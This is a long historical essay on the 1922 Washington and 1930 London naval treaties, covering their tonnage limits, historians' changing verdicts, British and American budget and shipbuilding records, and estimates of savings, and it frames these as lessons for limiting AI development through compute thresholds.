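# Historians' verdicts on interwar naval limitation and what they imply for limiting AI

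## What the naval treaties limited and how opinion of them has changed

Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers limited their fleets by treaty. The Washington Treaty of February 1922 capped the capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. In 1921 governments judged naval power mainly by counting capital ships. The London Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. The treaty system consists of these two treaties, the political agreements on the Pacific that accompanied the first, and a weaker successor treaty of 1936. Japan left the system at the end of 1936 and went to war with Britain and the United States five years later. Historians still disagree over whether limitation saved money and calmed a rivalry, or left the two democracies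 weaker when that war came.

The argument now matters to people who study artificial intelligence. Governments that wanted to limit AI development would need something to count, as the naval powers counted tonnage in 1922. One candidate is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, given in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or ban applies.

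### The building programmes of 1921 and Hughes's offer

Three governments were building or planning capital ships in 1921. The American 1916 programme called for ten battleships and six battle cruisers, enough to create a navy equal to any other. According to the proposal accompanying the opening speeches in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes 1921), one of the sixteen was finished and some others were more than 80 per cent complete, at a cost so far of more than $330 million. Japan's eight-eight programme called for eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers. The *Nagato* was in service, the *Mutsu* was afloat, and four more ships were under construction. Japan had assembled material for another two, and the remaining eight were only planned.

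Britain had the largest fleet, but most of its ships were older designs. It had spent money on four new ships of the *Hood* type but had not yet laid them down. The war had weakened its economy, and it could ill afford a building race. Erik Goldstein, in his chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994), describes an empire that also faced revolts in Ireland and India and had to decide whether to renew its alliance with Japan.

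Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 with a list of ships to destroy. The journalist William Allen White called it "the most intensely dramatic moment I have ever witnessed" (quoted in Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference*, 2020).

| Power | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
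| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

The total comes to 1,878,043 tons. That tonnage includes the four British *Hoods*, but the usual count of 66 ships omits them; the full count is 70. Japan would also have abandoned the eight ships that it had only planned, which neither the tonnage nor the count includes.

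Hughes argued that governments could not regulate a building competition and had to end it, because each programme gave a rival grounds for the next. He based the bargain on each navy's existing strength and proposed a building holiday of at least ten years, during which nobody would start a new capital ship. On the advice of American naval experts, he treated capital-ship tonnage as a fair measure of the relative strength of whole navies. Tonnage was a countable proxy, something easy to measure that a treaty limits in place of the power its parties want to limit. His plan also set totals for smaller warships and submarines, in proportion to the capital ships, but left out naval aircraft because anyone could readily adapt certain commercial aircraft to naval use.

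### The terms of the Washington Treaty

The five powers signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. Secondary accounts give different tonnages, so the official text is the safest guide. The Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) names every capital ship that each power could keep.

| Power | Capital ships kept, after agreed exchanges | Tonnage of those ships | Ceiling for replacements | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
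|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 20 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The exchanges arose because Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* in 1923. Japan gave up the older *Settsu* instead. To restore the balance, the United States could finish two *West Virginia*-class ships if it scrapped two old ones, and Britain could build two new ships if it scrapped four.

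The treaty limited the capital-ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, also written 10:10:6. The ratio applied to the ceilings for replacements, not to the fleets of the 1920s. Once the exchanges were complete, Japan would hold about 57 per cent of the American tonnage and 54 per cent of the British. The treaty's replacement schedules did not reach the exact ratio until 1942, with fifteen ships each for the United States and Britain and nine for Japan. By agreeing to equal ceilings, Britain accepted parity, meaning that the American navy might equal its own.

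The treaty counted tonnage in standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve feed water for its boilers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. An aircraft carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, though each power could build two of up to 33,000 and could use hulls otherwise due for scrapping. Every other fighting ship had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry no gun above 8 inches. Within those limits a power could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked. Britain had asked to abolish submarines and the Americans had offered two sets of quotas, but the powers agreed on neither, as a minister told the House of Commons in UK Parliament's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*.

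The building holiday ran until November 1931, with exceptions for the two British ships and some replacements that France and Italy could begin from 1927. Navies could modernise old capital ships within narrow rules, mainly by adding up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack. The powers promised to tell one another the names, dates, tonnage and main dimensions of replacement ships, but they made no provision for inspection.

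Article XIX, the non-fortification clause, froze bases and coast defences on listed possessions in the Pacific. For the United States, it covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians but not Hawaii. Britain accepted the freeze at Hong Kong and on its Pacific islands east of 110 degrees east, with exceptions for Australia, New Zealand and islands near Canada. Singapore lay outside the zone. Japan accepted it for Formosa, the Pescadores and several island chains, including the Kuriles and the Bonins. With this clause, the treaty limited where a fleet could operate as well as how large it could be.

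### The other agreements and the end of limits

Two political treaties accompanied the naval one, and neither committed its parties to fight. In the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, Britain, France, Japan and the United States promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to confer if a dispute or an outside threat arose. The treaty also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan. The Nine-Power Treaty of February 1922, which China and Japan both signed, bound its parties to respect China's independence and to keep China's trade open to all countries on equal terms.

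By the late 1920s the gap in the naval limits had become a problem because navies were competing to build "treaty cruisers", ships of the full 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes how France and Japan used cruisers and submarines to offset their smaller allowance of capital ships. The London Treaty of April 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) closed much of that gap for the three largest navies. It allowed Britain 15 heavy cruisers (those with guns above 6.1 inches), the United States 18 and Japan 12. Japan was allowed 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in destroyers and the same tonnage in submarines, 52,700 tons. The quotas did not cover France and Italy.

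The same treaty extended the building holiday to the end of 1936 and removed nine capital ships from the fighting fleets. This reduced the three navies to 15, 15 and 9 capital ships, years ahead of the Washington schedules.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington Treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all had refused. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, replied for the United States that nations with different defensive needs could have equal security without equal armaments. Privately, an American telegram in the files of the U.S. Department of State conceded that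 Japan had a legal right to end the naval treaty, but held that it had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty.

The Washington and London limits expired on 31 December 1936. Earlier that year the United States, France and Britain, without Japan, had signed a replacement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps). It still restricted the size and guns of individual ships and required the signatories to exchange information about construction, but set no fleet totals.

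### Seventy years of verdicts

Ernest May, a historian of American foreign policy, traced the reputation of the naval treaties in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's volume. He found that each generation had drawn from them the lesson that suited its own debate about arms.

In the 1920s, commentators attributed the success of the Washington Conference to Hughes's boldness, and when later conferences achieved less, they blamed the negotiators for lacking his nerve. Some of the early praise was more careful. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, an editorial on the opening offer, credited the Americans with "a noble sincerity of purpose" but expected the difficulty to come from Japan. It argued that a pause in warship building would make Japan's inferiority at sea permanent, and that Japan would want compensation on the Asian mainland.

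Military and naval officers had objected from the start. They held that a government should match its forces to the threats it faced, and that the treaties instead set them according to money and domestic politics. American officers also objected to Article XIX, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* argued in 1927 put the United States at a disadvantage. The surprise and popularity of Hughes's proposal had left the admirals at Washington powerless. They had more say at the later conferences, which May connects with the slow progress on limiting other types of warship. More people came to share the officers' view of the Washington Conference in the 1930s, once Japan was fighting in China and the powers were building warships again, and commentators began to cite the conference as a case of wishful thinking.

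Opinion of the treaties changed slowly. When Japan gave notice, *The Times* still called the treaty a "model edifice" of international agreement, a phrase that British Official Wireless' *Naval Treaty* relayed abroad, and Hull maintained that the treaties had served all their signatories. Hull was defending his government's policy, so his statement is better evidence of that policy than of the treaties' effects. Still, it shows that the officers had not yet won the argument by the end of 1934.

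Harold and Margaret Sprout published the first serious history, *Toward a New Order of Sea Power*, in 1940, when Europe was at war but the United States was not yet. They concluded that the conference had prevented a new arms race, which supported taking risks for peace, but had also fed illusions that the democracies were slower than others to give up, which left them at a disadvantage. They therefore wanted negotiators to settle the details, police compliance and depend as little as possible on good will. The claim about the arms race is a counterfactual, and it holds only if legislatures would have kept paying for the ships that Hughes proposed to scrap had there been no treaties.

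Early in the Cold War, calls for enforcement replaced praise for risk-taking. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Sceptics of this and similar schemes cited the naval treaties as proof that such agreements needed tight enforcement. The treaties are rather poor evidence for that claim, because the Washington limits ended when Japan gave notice under the treaty's own rules, which no inspector could have prevented.

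As tension eased, the United States and the Soviet Union began to negotiate limits on nuclear missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and readers drew other lessons from the naval treaties. Hedley Bull, a political scientist at Oxford, warned that limits on one weapon could push rivals towards others. Meanwhile, archival histories displaced the Sprouts' book. Stephen Roskill and William Braisted covered the British and American navies, Sadao Asada covered relations between Japan and the United States, and Thomas Buckley and Roger Dingman wrote on the conference itself. All stressed how far domestic politics had shaped policy. As SALT ran into trouble between the White House and Congress, political scientists took from these histories a warning against signing agreements that lacked lasting public support. They also warned against assuming that public opinion would restrain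 the Soviet side.

May's pattern applies better to the people who drew these lessons than to the historians whose work they used. Asada finished his dissertation in 1962 and Roskill published his first volume in 1968, before SALT began, so SALT's troubles cannot have influenced their findings. Governments and political scientists later chose which of those findings to use. Some of these choices were openly partisan. May describes Harlow Hyde's *Scraps of Paper* (1988), for example, as a polemic on the risks of any arms control agreement.

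The 1994 volume belongs to what May called a third wave. It gave more room to France, Italy, China and the British Dominions, and after the Cold War the political treaties looked as important as the tonnage limits. May grouped the conference with the Locarno treaties of 1925 and other regional settlements that together formed a new international order. He argued that all of them depended on the North American economy and collapsed when the Great Depression struck. Governments in the early 1990s were again building regional systems, and May asked whether these could survive a comparable shock. *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, a later Global Maritime History essay with a similar approach, describes the conference as the source of new diplomatic methods that replaced those used before 1914.

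Goldstein and Maurer, who edited the 1994 volume, were harsher than May was in its foreword. They wrote that the conference looks futile from the vantage point of the Second World War, and that Britain and the United States rearmed too slowly in the 1930s because of the limits it had set. May's explanation starts with the Depression, while theirs starts with the treaties. If an economic collapse destroyed a sound arrangement, its design may be worth copying now, but if the arrangement itself disarmed the countries that kept to it, a copy could do the same.

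Advocates and critics of limits on AI are the latest to use this history to argue a case, and May's account gives readers reason to ask what each kind of record can establish before accepting a lesson from it. Budgets can show whether and when naval spending fell, but not, by themselves, that the treaties caused the fall, since Britain had budgeted since 1919 under the Ten Year Rule, which assumed that no great war would come within ten years. Shipbuilding records can test the charge that the treaties slowed rearmament, because if Britain and the United States built less than the treaties allowed, something else was holding them back. British cabinet papers can help explain why ministers accepted parity and whether they thought they had a choice.

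Japanese navy records can show whether officers opposed the ratio as a military danger or as an insult. The difference matters because extra security might satisfy officers who feared the danger but would do little for those who felt insulted. War plans record what admirals believed they had lost through the limits and Article XIX, and the campaigns of 1941-42 offer a rough check on those beliefs. Theories of arms control describe the conditions under which rivals should be able to agree, and we can look for those conditions among the governments and companies building AI in 2026.

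## Budget figures and the question of whether the treaties saved money

Britain spent 29 per cent less on its navy in 1923 than in 1921, and the United States spent 49 per cent less. The Washington Treaty came between those years. The amount the treaty saved is the difference between what each government spent and what it would have spent without the treaty, which may not match the fall in spending since 1921.

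Percentages in the table below are shares of all national government spending. British fiscal years begin in April, and American fiscal years end in June of the year named.

| Year | Britain, navy | United States, navy | Japan, share of national budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | £154.1m (9%) | $2,002m | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1920 | £92.5m (8%) | $736m (12%) | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1921 | £76.0m (7%) | $650m (15%) | about 50%, army and navy |
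| 1922 | £58.5m (7%) | $477m | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1923 | £54.1m (7%) | $333m | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1924 | £55.7m (7%) | $322m (estimate) | about 15%, navy alone |
| 1926 | £57.1m (7%) | near the 1923 level | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1929 | £56.0m (7%) | near the 1923 level | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1932 | £50.2m (6%) | near the 1923 level | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1934 | £56.6m (7%) | rearmament begins | over 25%, army and navy |
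| 1935 | £64.9m (8%) | rearmament | over 25%, army and navy |
| 1936 | £81.0m (9%) | rearmament | over 25%, army and navy |

The British figures are the best supported. The 1924 share matches the one William Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty, gave the House of Commons (Hansard, 1925), and The Naval Review's *Depression and Recession* lists the same amounts for 1932 and 1935.

The American figures up to 1923 come from *Collated Ideas Holding Post*, a hobby forum thread that cites no source for them, so they need some caution. They fit the American estimate for 1924 that a minister quoted in Hansard, $322.1 million. They also roughly fit the account of Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy. He wrote in 1991 that naval spending fell after the treaty to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934. The forum's figures show a fall to a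 sixth of the 1919 level but a quarter of the 1918 level, so he may have used the wrong starting year. The American percentages are the forum's figures as a share of total ordinary spending, as reported by the U.S. Treasury Department.

For most years the Japanese column gives only a minimum figure. It comes from the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, which reports that the army and navy together accounted for more than 25 per cent of government spending in every year from 1894 to 1945.

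### Japan's naval share in 1921

Histories often repeat that the navy took about a third of Japan's budget in 1921, but press reports from that year give a combined figure for the army and navy. In January the Evening Post's *Japanese Budget* (1921) reported that half the budget was for the two services, and in March the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported that the Diet, Japan's parliament, had passed a budget giving half the national revenue to armaments. On those figures, the navy took a third of the budget only if it received two-thirds of the military money.

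It is plausible that the navy took a third of Japan's budget in the middle of the eight-eight programme. *Naval Treaties* (2026), a blog post by Friar Musings, reports that the vice-minister of finance warned the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, that building the new fleet would take 20 to 30 per cent of the national budget. Running it afterwards would take a similar share. During construction, the navy also had to cover pay and fuel for the existing fleet, which could easily have brought its total to a third.

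*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American article reproduced by Teaching American History, makes the higher claim that Japan spent "very nearly one half" of its revenue on the navy alone. If the newspapers were right, this claim must be wrong, because it would have left almost nothing for the army. The article also puts American naval spending at less than a tenth of federal revenue, but the figures above put it at about 12 per cent in 1921.

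Bridgeman put the Japanese navy's share at about 15 per cent by 1924-25. If the figure of a third is correct, the share had more than halved in three years. But Bridgeman's percentage excluded a special war fund, and Japan had borrowed to pay gratuities to the officers and men it discharged because of the treaty. Rebuilding after the 1923 earthquake also raised other public spending, which lowered the navy's share of the total. Comparisons with Britain also need care. When Bridgeman gave his figures, another member objected that Britain's share looked small because interest on the national debt took up so much of the budget.

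### Cuts that began before the treaty

Most of the fall from wartime spending came before the treaty. Britain's annual naval spending dropped by £100 million between 1919 and 1923, and £78 million of that had come by 1921. Much of this was demobilisation. The *British Navy Estimates* for 1919-20 still provided for 280,000 men, compared with 151,000 in 1914-15.

The men who stayed cost more than before the war. Average pay rose from about £58 a head in the 1914-15 estimates to £93 in the 1919-20 estimates. This helps to explain why, according to Hansard, the navy cost £55.7 million in 1924-25, up from £48.7 million in 1913-14, despite having fewer ships. In 1922-23, wages, food and clothing took 36 per cent of naval spending, pensions took 18 per cent, and contracts with private firms for building and repairs took less than 6 per cent. Cancelling battleships could therefore cut only a small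 part of that year's budget, although it could prevent a large increase later.

The slump of 1920-21 increased the pressure for cuts. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Britain's gross domestic product fell 9.7 per cent in 1921, and that even conservative newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded deep reductions. Prices were also falling, so the navy could buy the same goods for less, and part of the fall in cash spending required no reduction in ships or men.

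In August 1921 the British government appointed a committee under Sir Eric Geddes, a businessman and former First Lord of the Admiralty, to find savings across the public services. The committee thought the navy's estimates were too generous. It recommended a reduction that didn't include any savings from cuts to the fleet or new building that might follow from the Washington Conference, and it expected a closer review of the manning of ships and shore bases to find further savings. These cuts would have reduced the naval budget even if the conference had failed. The Ten Year Rule had also put downward pressure on the budget since 1919.

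Army spending offers a rough check on the treaty's effect, because no treaty limited the army. It fell by 46 per cent between 1921 and 1923, while naval spending fell by 29 per cent and total government spending by 27 per cent. If naval spending had fallen by the same percentage as total spending, it would have been about £55.5 million in 1923, £1.5 million more than it was. The comparison is crude because the army was still giving up commitments left over from the war, and without the treaty the navy would have been paying for four very large new ships. Even so, most of the fall in British naval spending in these years looks like part of a general cut in government spending.

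The treaty could more plausibly have reduced American spending, because the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction in 1921. But Congress was already cutting the naval budget. According to Hoffman, it rejected President Wilson's request in 1919 to double the 1916 programme, slowed the building it had already approved, and cut the money for crews well below what the navy thought the existing fleet needed. It then reduced the naval budget again and voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference. Hoffman treats the treaty as a result of this mood. The timing partly supports him, since spending in the year to June 1922 was 27 per cent lower than the year before, and the treaty was not signed until February 1922.

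### A worked estimate for Britain

Britain is the easiest country to estimate for, because it had barely started its new ships and so had spent little on them. The estimate below is illustrative and rests on one price. Buxton and Johnston's *The Battleship Builders*, as quoted in the forum thread *Optimize the RN for WWII*, puts the expected cost of a 35,000-ton *King George V* class battleship in July 1936 at £7.47 million, including guns and ammunition. That is just over £213 a ton. Ships ordered in 1921 might have cost more, because wages and material prices were still falling from their wartime peak.

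Hughes's list put the four cancelled British ships at 172,000 tons. At £213 a ton, they would have cost £36.7 million. The treaty let Britain build two smaller battleships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, and their cost, £14.9 million at the same price per ton, reduces the saving. Money already spent on the cancelled ships, and any compensation to their builders, also reduces the saving because it bought nothing. The estimate deducts £1 million for this, which is a guess.

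The building holiday meant keeping old battleships for longer and modernising them. Adding the full 3,000 tons of permitted protection to each of ten ships would have cost £6.4 million, at about £213 per ton. New engines or guns would have cost more.

The treaty also reduced Britain's running costs. Pay, food and clothing came to about £133 a man in the estimates for 1919-20. Without the treaty, Britain would have had two more ships in service, each with a crew of about 1,400. At £133 a man, their crews would have cost about £370,000 a year, or £4.1 million from 1926 to 1936. Fuel and repairs would have added to this.

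The cruisers are the hardest item to judge. Between 1927 and 1930 the Royal Navy completed eleven cruisers of the full 10,000 tons, worth about £23.5 million at the same price per ton. Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade with or without a treaty, but the treaty encouraged navies to build cruisers of this size, so the table includes half their cost as a cost of the treaty.

| Item (£ million) | Britain would have finished all four ships | The Cabinet would have cut the order to two |
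|---|---|---|
| New ships built without a treaty | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| Crews of the two extra ships, 1926-36 | 4.1 | 0 |
| *Nelson* and *Rodney* | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Cancellation | −1.0 | 0 |
| Extra modernisation | −6.4 | 0 |
| Half the cost of eleven cruisers | −11.7 | −11.7 |
| Net saving | 6.8 | −8.2 |

If Britain would have finished all four ships without the treaty, the treaty saved it about £7 million, less than 1 per cent of the £866 million that the navy spent between 1922 and 1936. The saving rises to £18.5 million if none of the cruisers were built because of the treaty, and becomes a loss of about £5 million if all of them were.

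The right-hand column assumes that the Cabinet would have cut the order in half to save money even without the treaty. Cancellation and modernisation then cost the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison. The treaty still made the two remaining ships smaller and cheaper, but this saved only £3.5 million. Counting half the cruisers as a cost of the treaty, Britain was about £8 million worse off. A cut like this is plausible, since according to Hoffman the Cabinet had decided in August 1919 to stop all warship construction in progress and seek a naval agreement with the United States.

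Neither column includes the cost of Britain matching all sixteen ships of the American 1916 programme, the possibility that mattered most to people who feared a race. Britain would have needed twelve more ships of 43,000 tons, which would have cost another £110 million, excluding crews' pay. Spread over the fifteen years to 1936, that would have added about an eighth to the naval budget. The National Interest reports that in 1921 British leaders feared the American programme would leave Britain behind unless it accepted "overwhelming expenditure".

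The same method gives a larger saving for the United States. Hughes listed fifteen unfinished American ships totaling 618,000 tons. At the British price, converted at $4.87 to the pound, they would have cost about $640 million, of which the United States had already spent $330 million. The remaining $310 million is close to a full year of naval spending at the 1923 rate. The navy still spent some of that money finishing two of the battleships and converting two battle cruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Allowing for higher American wages would raise the estimate. But the saving is real only if Congress would otherwise have paid for the ships, and its record since 1919 gives good reason to doubt that it would have paid for all of them on time.

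### The later bill for rearmament

Britain later had to spend part of what it had not spent in the 1920s. In November 1935 it approved a plan, printed in *Naval Programmes of New Construction*, to begin seven capital ships between 1937 and 1939, four aircraft carriers by 1942, and five cruisers a year until 1939. At the 1936 price, the seven capital ships alone would cost £52 million. Naval spending had already risen from £50.2 million in 1932 to £64.9 million in 1935, and it reached £81 million in 1936.

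Subtracting this whole bill from the saving would be wrong, because Britain's battleships mostly dated from the First World War and would have needed replacing with or without a treaty. The holiday delayed the payment, which saved Britain the interest on the money. If Britain would otherwise have begun the seven ships five years earlier, the delay was worth about £9 million at 4 per cent interest. Building in a hurry could have cancelled that gain, particularly as British shipyards had lost capacity in the meantime. Rearmament was also a response to threats from Germany, Italy and Japan that had little to do with tonnage limits and that Britain would have had to meet anyway.

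### Why estimates of the saving differ

Historians who think the treaties saved a lot of money base their comparison on the ships that governments had announced. Goldstein and Maurer write that the conference averted a looming race in "monster capital ships", and that race would have been very expensive if all three programmes had gone ahead. Japanese ministers had the same comparison in mind. Kato, who led Japan's delegation at Washington, silenced his own naval officers partly by appealing to the nation's financial health. The National Interest quotes Takahashi, another supporter of the treaty, telling the Diet that because of the conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future". Both men were defending a policy, but they also knew the state of Japan's finances.

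Japan probably had the most to gain. O'Neil (2003), in *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure*, compiles figures that put its economy in 1921 at less than a fifth of the size of the American one, adjusted for purchasing power. A programme of sixteen capital ships was therefore a far heavier burden for Japan than for the United States. But that burden also made Japan less likely to finish its eight-eight fleet, which weakens the case for a large saving, because giving up ships it could never have paid for would have saved nothing.

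Those who judge the saving small start from what legislatures were willing to fund. Hoffman concludes that the American and British navies would have been no bigger without the treaties, which implies that the treaties saved those two countries very little. The American article of 1922 argued similarly that more than half of the tonnage due for scrapping was too old, slow or weakly armed for a modern battle fleet, and that some American naval authorities had wanted for years to dispose of fifteen of the seventeen old battleships on the American list. If they had succeeded, the navy would have saved the running costs of those ships without a treaty.

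Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute, doubts the saving for another reason. In Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), he calls the battleship holiday "a fiction" because competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. The British accounts partly support his view. Payments to private contractors rose from about £3.3 million in 1922-23 to nearly £9 million in 1927-28, as cruiser building picked up. But total naval spending stayed below its 1921 level until 1936. Britain could therefore spend much of its battleship savings on cruisers and still spend less on its navy than it had in 1921.

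How much money the treaties saved and whether they weakened the democracies, as critics charge, both depend on how many warships they kept from being built. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to the London conference of 1930, later wrote that Congress and the President, with public support, had prevented the building of warships in the years that followed, not the treaty. If he was right, they also deserve most of the credit for the money saved in those years. A critic who instead blames the treaties for the ships that Britain and the United States lacked in the 1930s should also credit the treaties with saving what those ships would have cost.

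## Shipbuilding records and the charge that limits left Britain and America unready

When war with Japan began in December 1941, the British and American battle fleets dated mostly from the First World War. Critics of the treaty system blame the limits. They argue that each agreement led politicians to expect another, that legislatures therefore refused to pay even for the ships the treaties allowed, and that Japan showed no such restraint. Shipbuilding records help to separate the ships that the treaties banned from those that governments could have built but did not, whether to save money or because the treaties had encouraged them to wait.

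### The case against the limits

Costlow, a former Pentagon official, makes the most direct recent statement of the charge in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (2022). He writes that Congress was reluctant to fund new or modernised warships because a later agreement might limit or scrap them, which would waste the money. American leaders also sometimes stayed below the limits because they believed that building ships provoked rivals to build more. He quotes a historian who found that American building fell behind Japan's between 1921 and 1938. The historian believed that American restraint brought no Japanese restraint in return and "may have tempted the Imperial Navy to engage in an unrestricted naval race".

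Kaufman (1990), in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, reappraised American attempts at naval limitation between the wars. Kaufman titled the chapter before the London conference of 1930 "Confounded Expectations" and the one after it "Confounded Expectations Again".

Thomas Buckley's complaint in "The Icarus Factor", his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's volume, is mainly about complacency and much less about ships that the treaties banned. He thought that Hughes had struck a good bargain in 1922 because Hughes tied the naval limits to political agreements on China and the Pacific. Later American leaders kept the ratio but neglected the politics. Buckley describes an obsession with 5:5:3, as if American security "somehow resided in those magic numbers", and notes that Coolidge and Hoover were willing to sign naval treaties without political terms.

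### Capital ships

The United States kept every capital ship the Washington Treaty allowed it and could not legally add more. Nofi, in *Book Review*, writes that the United States let its fleet fall below the permitted levels to save money. That is true of aircraft carriers and, after 1930, of smaller warships, but not of capital ships.

The table below tracks the capital ships the three main navies kept after the London Treaty of 1930. Average ages are in years, counted from the year each ship entered service.

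| Navy | Ships kept | Age in 1930 | Age in 1934 | Age in 1936 | Ships on 7 December 1941 | Age in 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 18.3 | 17 | 20.5 |
| Britain | 15 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 15 | 18.7 |
| Japan | 9 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 | 10 | 24.5 |

By December 1941 the United States had added two battleships, the *North Carolina* and the *Washington*. Britain had added three ships of the *King George V* class but had lost three older ships to German attacks. Japan had rearmed the *Hiei*, which it had turned into a training ship under the London Treaty. Its giant battleship, the *Yamato*, entered service later that month.

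The British, American and Japanese battle fleets aged together during the building holiday. Japan's was the oldest throughout, although Japan rebuilt its old ships extensively. In December 1941 Japan had 59 per cent as many capital ships as the United States, almost exactly the 1922 ratio.

Britain had the most ships to replace. The average age of its ships looks low only because the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* dated from 1927. The treaty allowed navies to replace ships at twenty years, and Buckley counted 10 American, 16 British and 5 Japanese ships that would be older than that in 1936. His count includes ships the navies gave up under the London Treaty. Without them, the figures are 7 of 15 American ships, 11 of 15 British and 4 of 9 Japanese.

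The dates on which Britain and the United States started new battleships suggest how much the ban delayed each of them. Britain laid down the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired, and three more ships of the class by the end of July. The United States did not begin the *North Carolina* until October. Britain would very probably have started sooner without the ban, but something else was delaying the Americans, at least in 1937.

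The Cabinet approved new capital ships in November 1935. If the yards had begun the five ships soon after that decision, a year earlier than they did, the last two would have been ready in the summer of 1941 instead of the summer of 1942. By this rough estimate, Britain would have had two more modern battleships in December 1941 without the ban, provided that British industry could have made the armour and guns a year earlier, which is doubtful.

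The Washington schedules would have allowed replacements from 1931, and the London Treaty postponed them to 1937. Few of those ships were likely to be built in that period anyway, because Britain had a financial crisis in 1931 and President Hoover opposed even the smaller ships that the London Treaty allowed. The loss was therefore probably much smaller than the schedules suggest.

The treaty may have improved the United States' balance with Japan. Buckley estimates that if the United States, Britain and Japan had all finished their 1921 programmes, their capital-ship tonnage in 1928 would have been in the ratio 10:11:9. Japan would then have had 90 per cent of the American tonnage, whereas the treaty capped it at 60 per cent. Japan probably could not have afforded its full programme, so 90 per cent is best read as an upper limit. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament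 Era, 1921-1937*, also thought it unlikely that the United States would ever have completed its 1916 programme. If it had, he thought, Japan would probably have built well above the treaty ratio.

Buckley dismisses as "nonsense" the claim that the United States gave up naval supremacy at Washington. The country gave up ships that might have brought supremacy later, if Congress had paid for them and Britain and Japan had not responded.

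### Aircraft carriers and smaller warships

Governments had more freedom with other types of ship. Once the London Treaty had set quotas for the smaller warships, the American shortfall was easy to measure. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill for the ships needed to bring the navy to treaty strength by 1936. The table compares the tonnage in his bill, as Andrade reports it, with the treaty allowances.

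| Type of ship | Allowed (tons) | New ships needed by 1936 (tons) | New ships as a share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 69,000 | 51% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 73,500 | 51% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 55,500 | 37% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 42,100 | 80% |
| Total | 481,200 | 240,100 | 50% |

The carrier figure is exactly the allowance left after the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and the light cruiser figure is the allowance left after ten *Omaha*-class ships. These carriers and cruisers would have added to the fleet, while the destroyers and submarines would mainly have replaced old ones.

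The ships in Britten's bill would have cost more than $500 million. The bill left out heavy cruisers, which Congress had already authorised. This may help explain why Buckley puts the cost of reaching treaty strength at over a billion dollars. Buckley also thinks the United States could have afforded another $100 million a year for its navy in the 1920s. At that rate, the country could have closed the gap in five to ten years.

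Congress took no action on Britten's bill. Its committees then approved a much smaller $90.6 million bill for a carrier, two cruisers (one with a flight deck) and four submarines, but Congress adjourned without passing it. It did vote money to begin eleven destroyers, which it had authorised in 1916 but never funded.

Britain was also below its limits. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) found that during the first four years of the London Treaty, Britain and the United States kept their cruiser, destroyer and submarine fleets at almost exactly their earlier size, well below the maximum. Britain was closer to its limit in carriers, with about 115,000 tons in service at the end of 1936, or 85 per cent of its allowance, compared with 60 per cent for the United States and 84 per cent for Japan.

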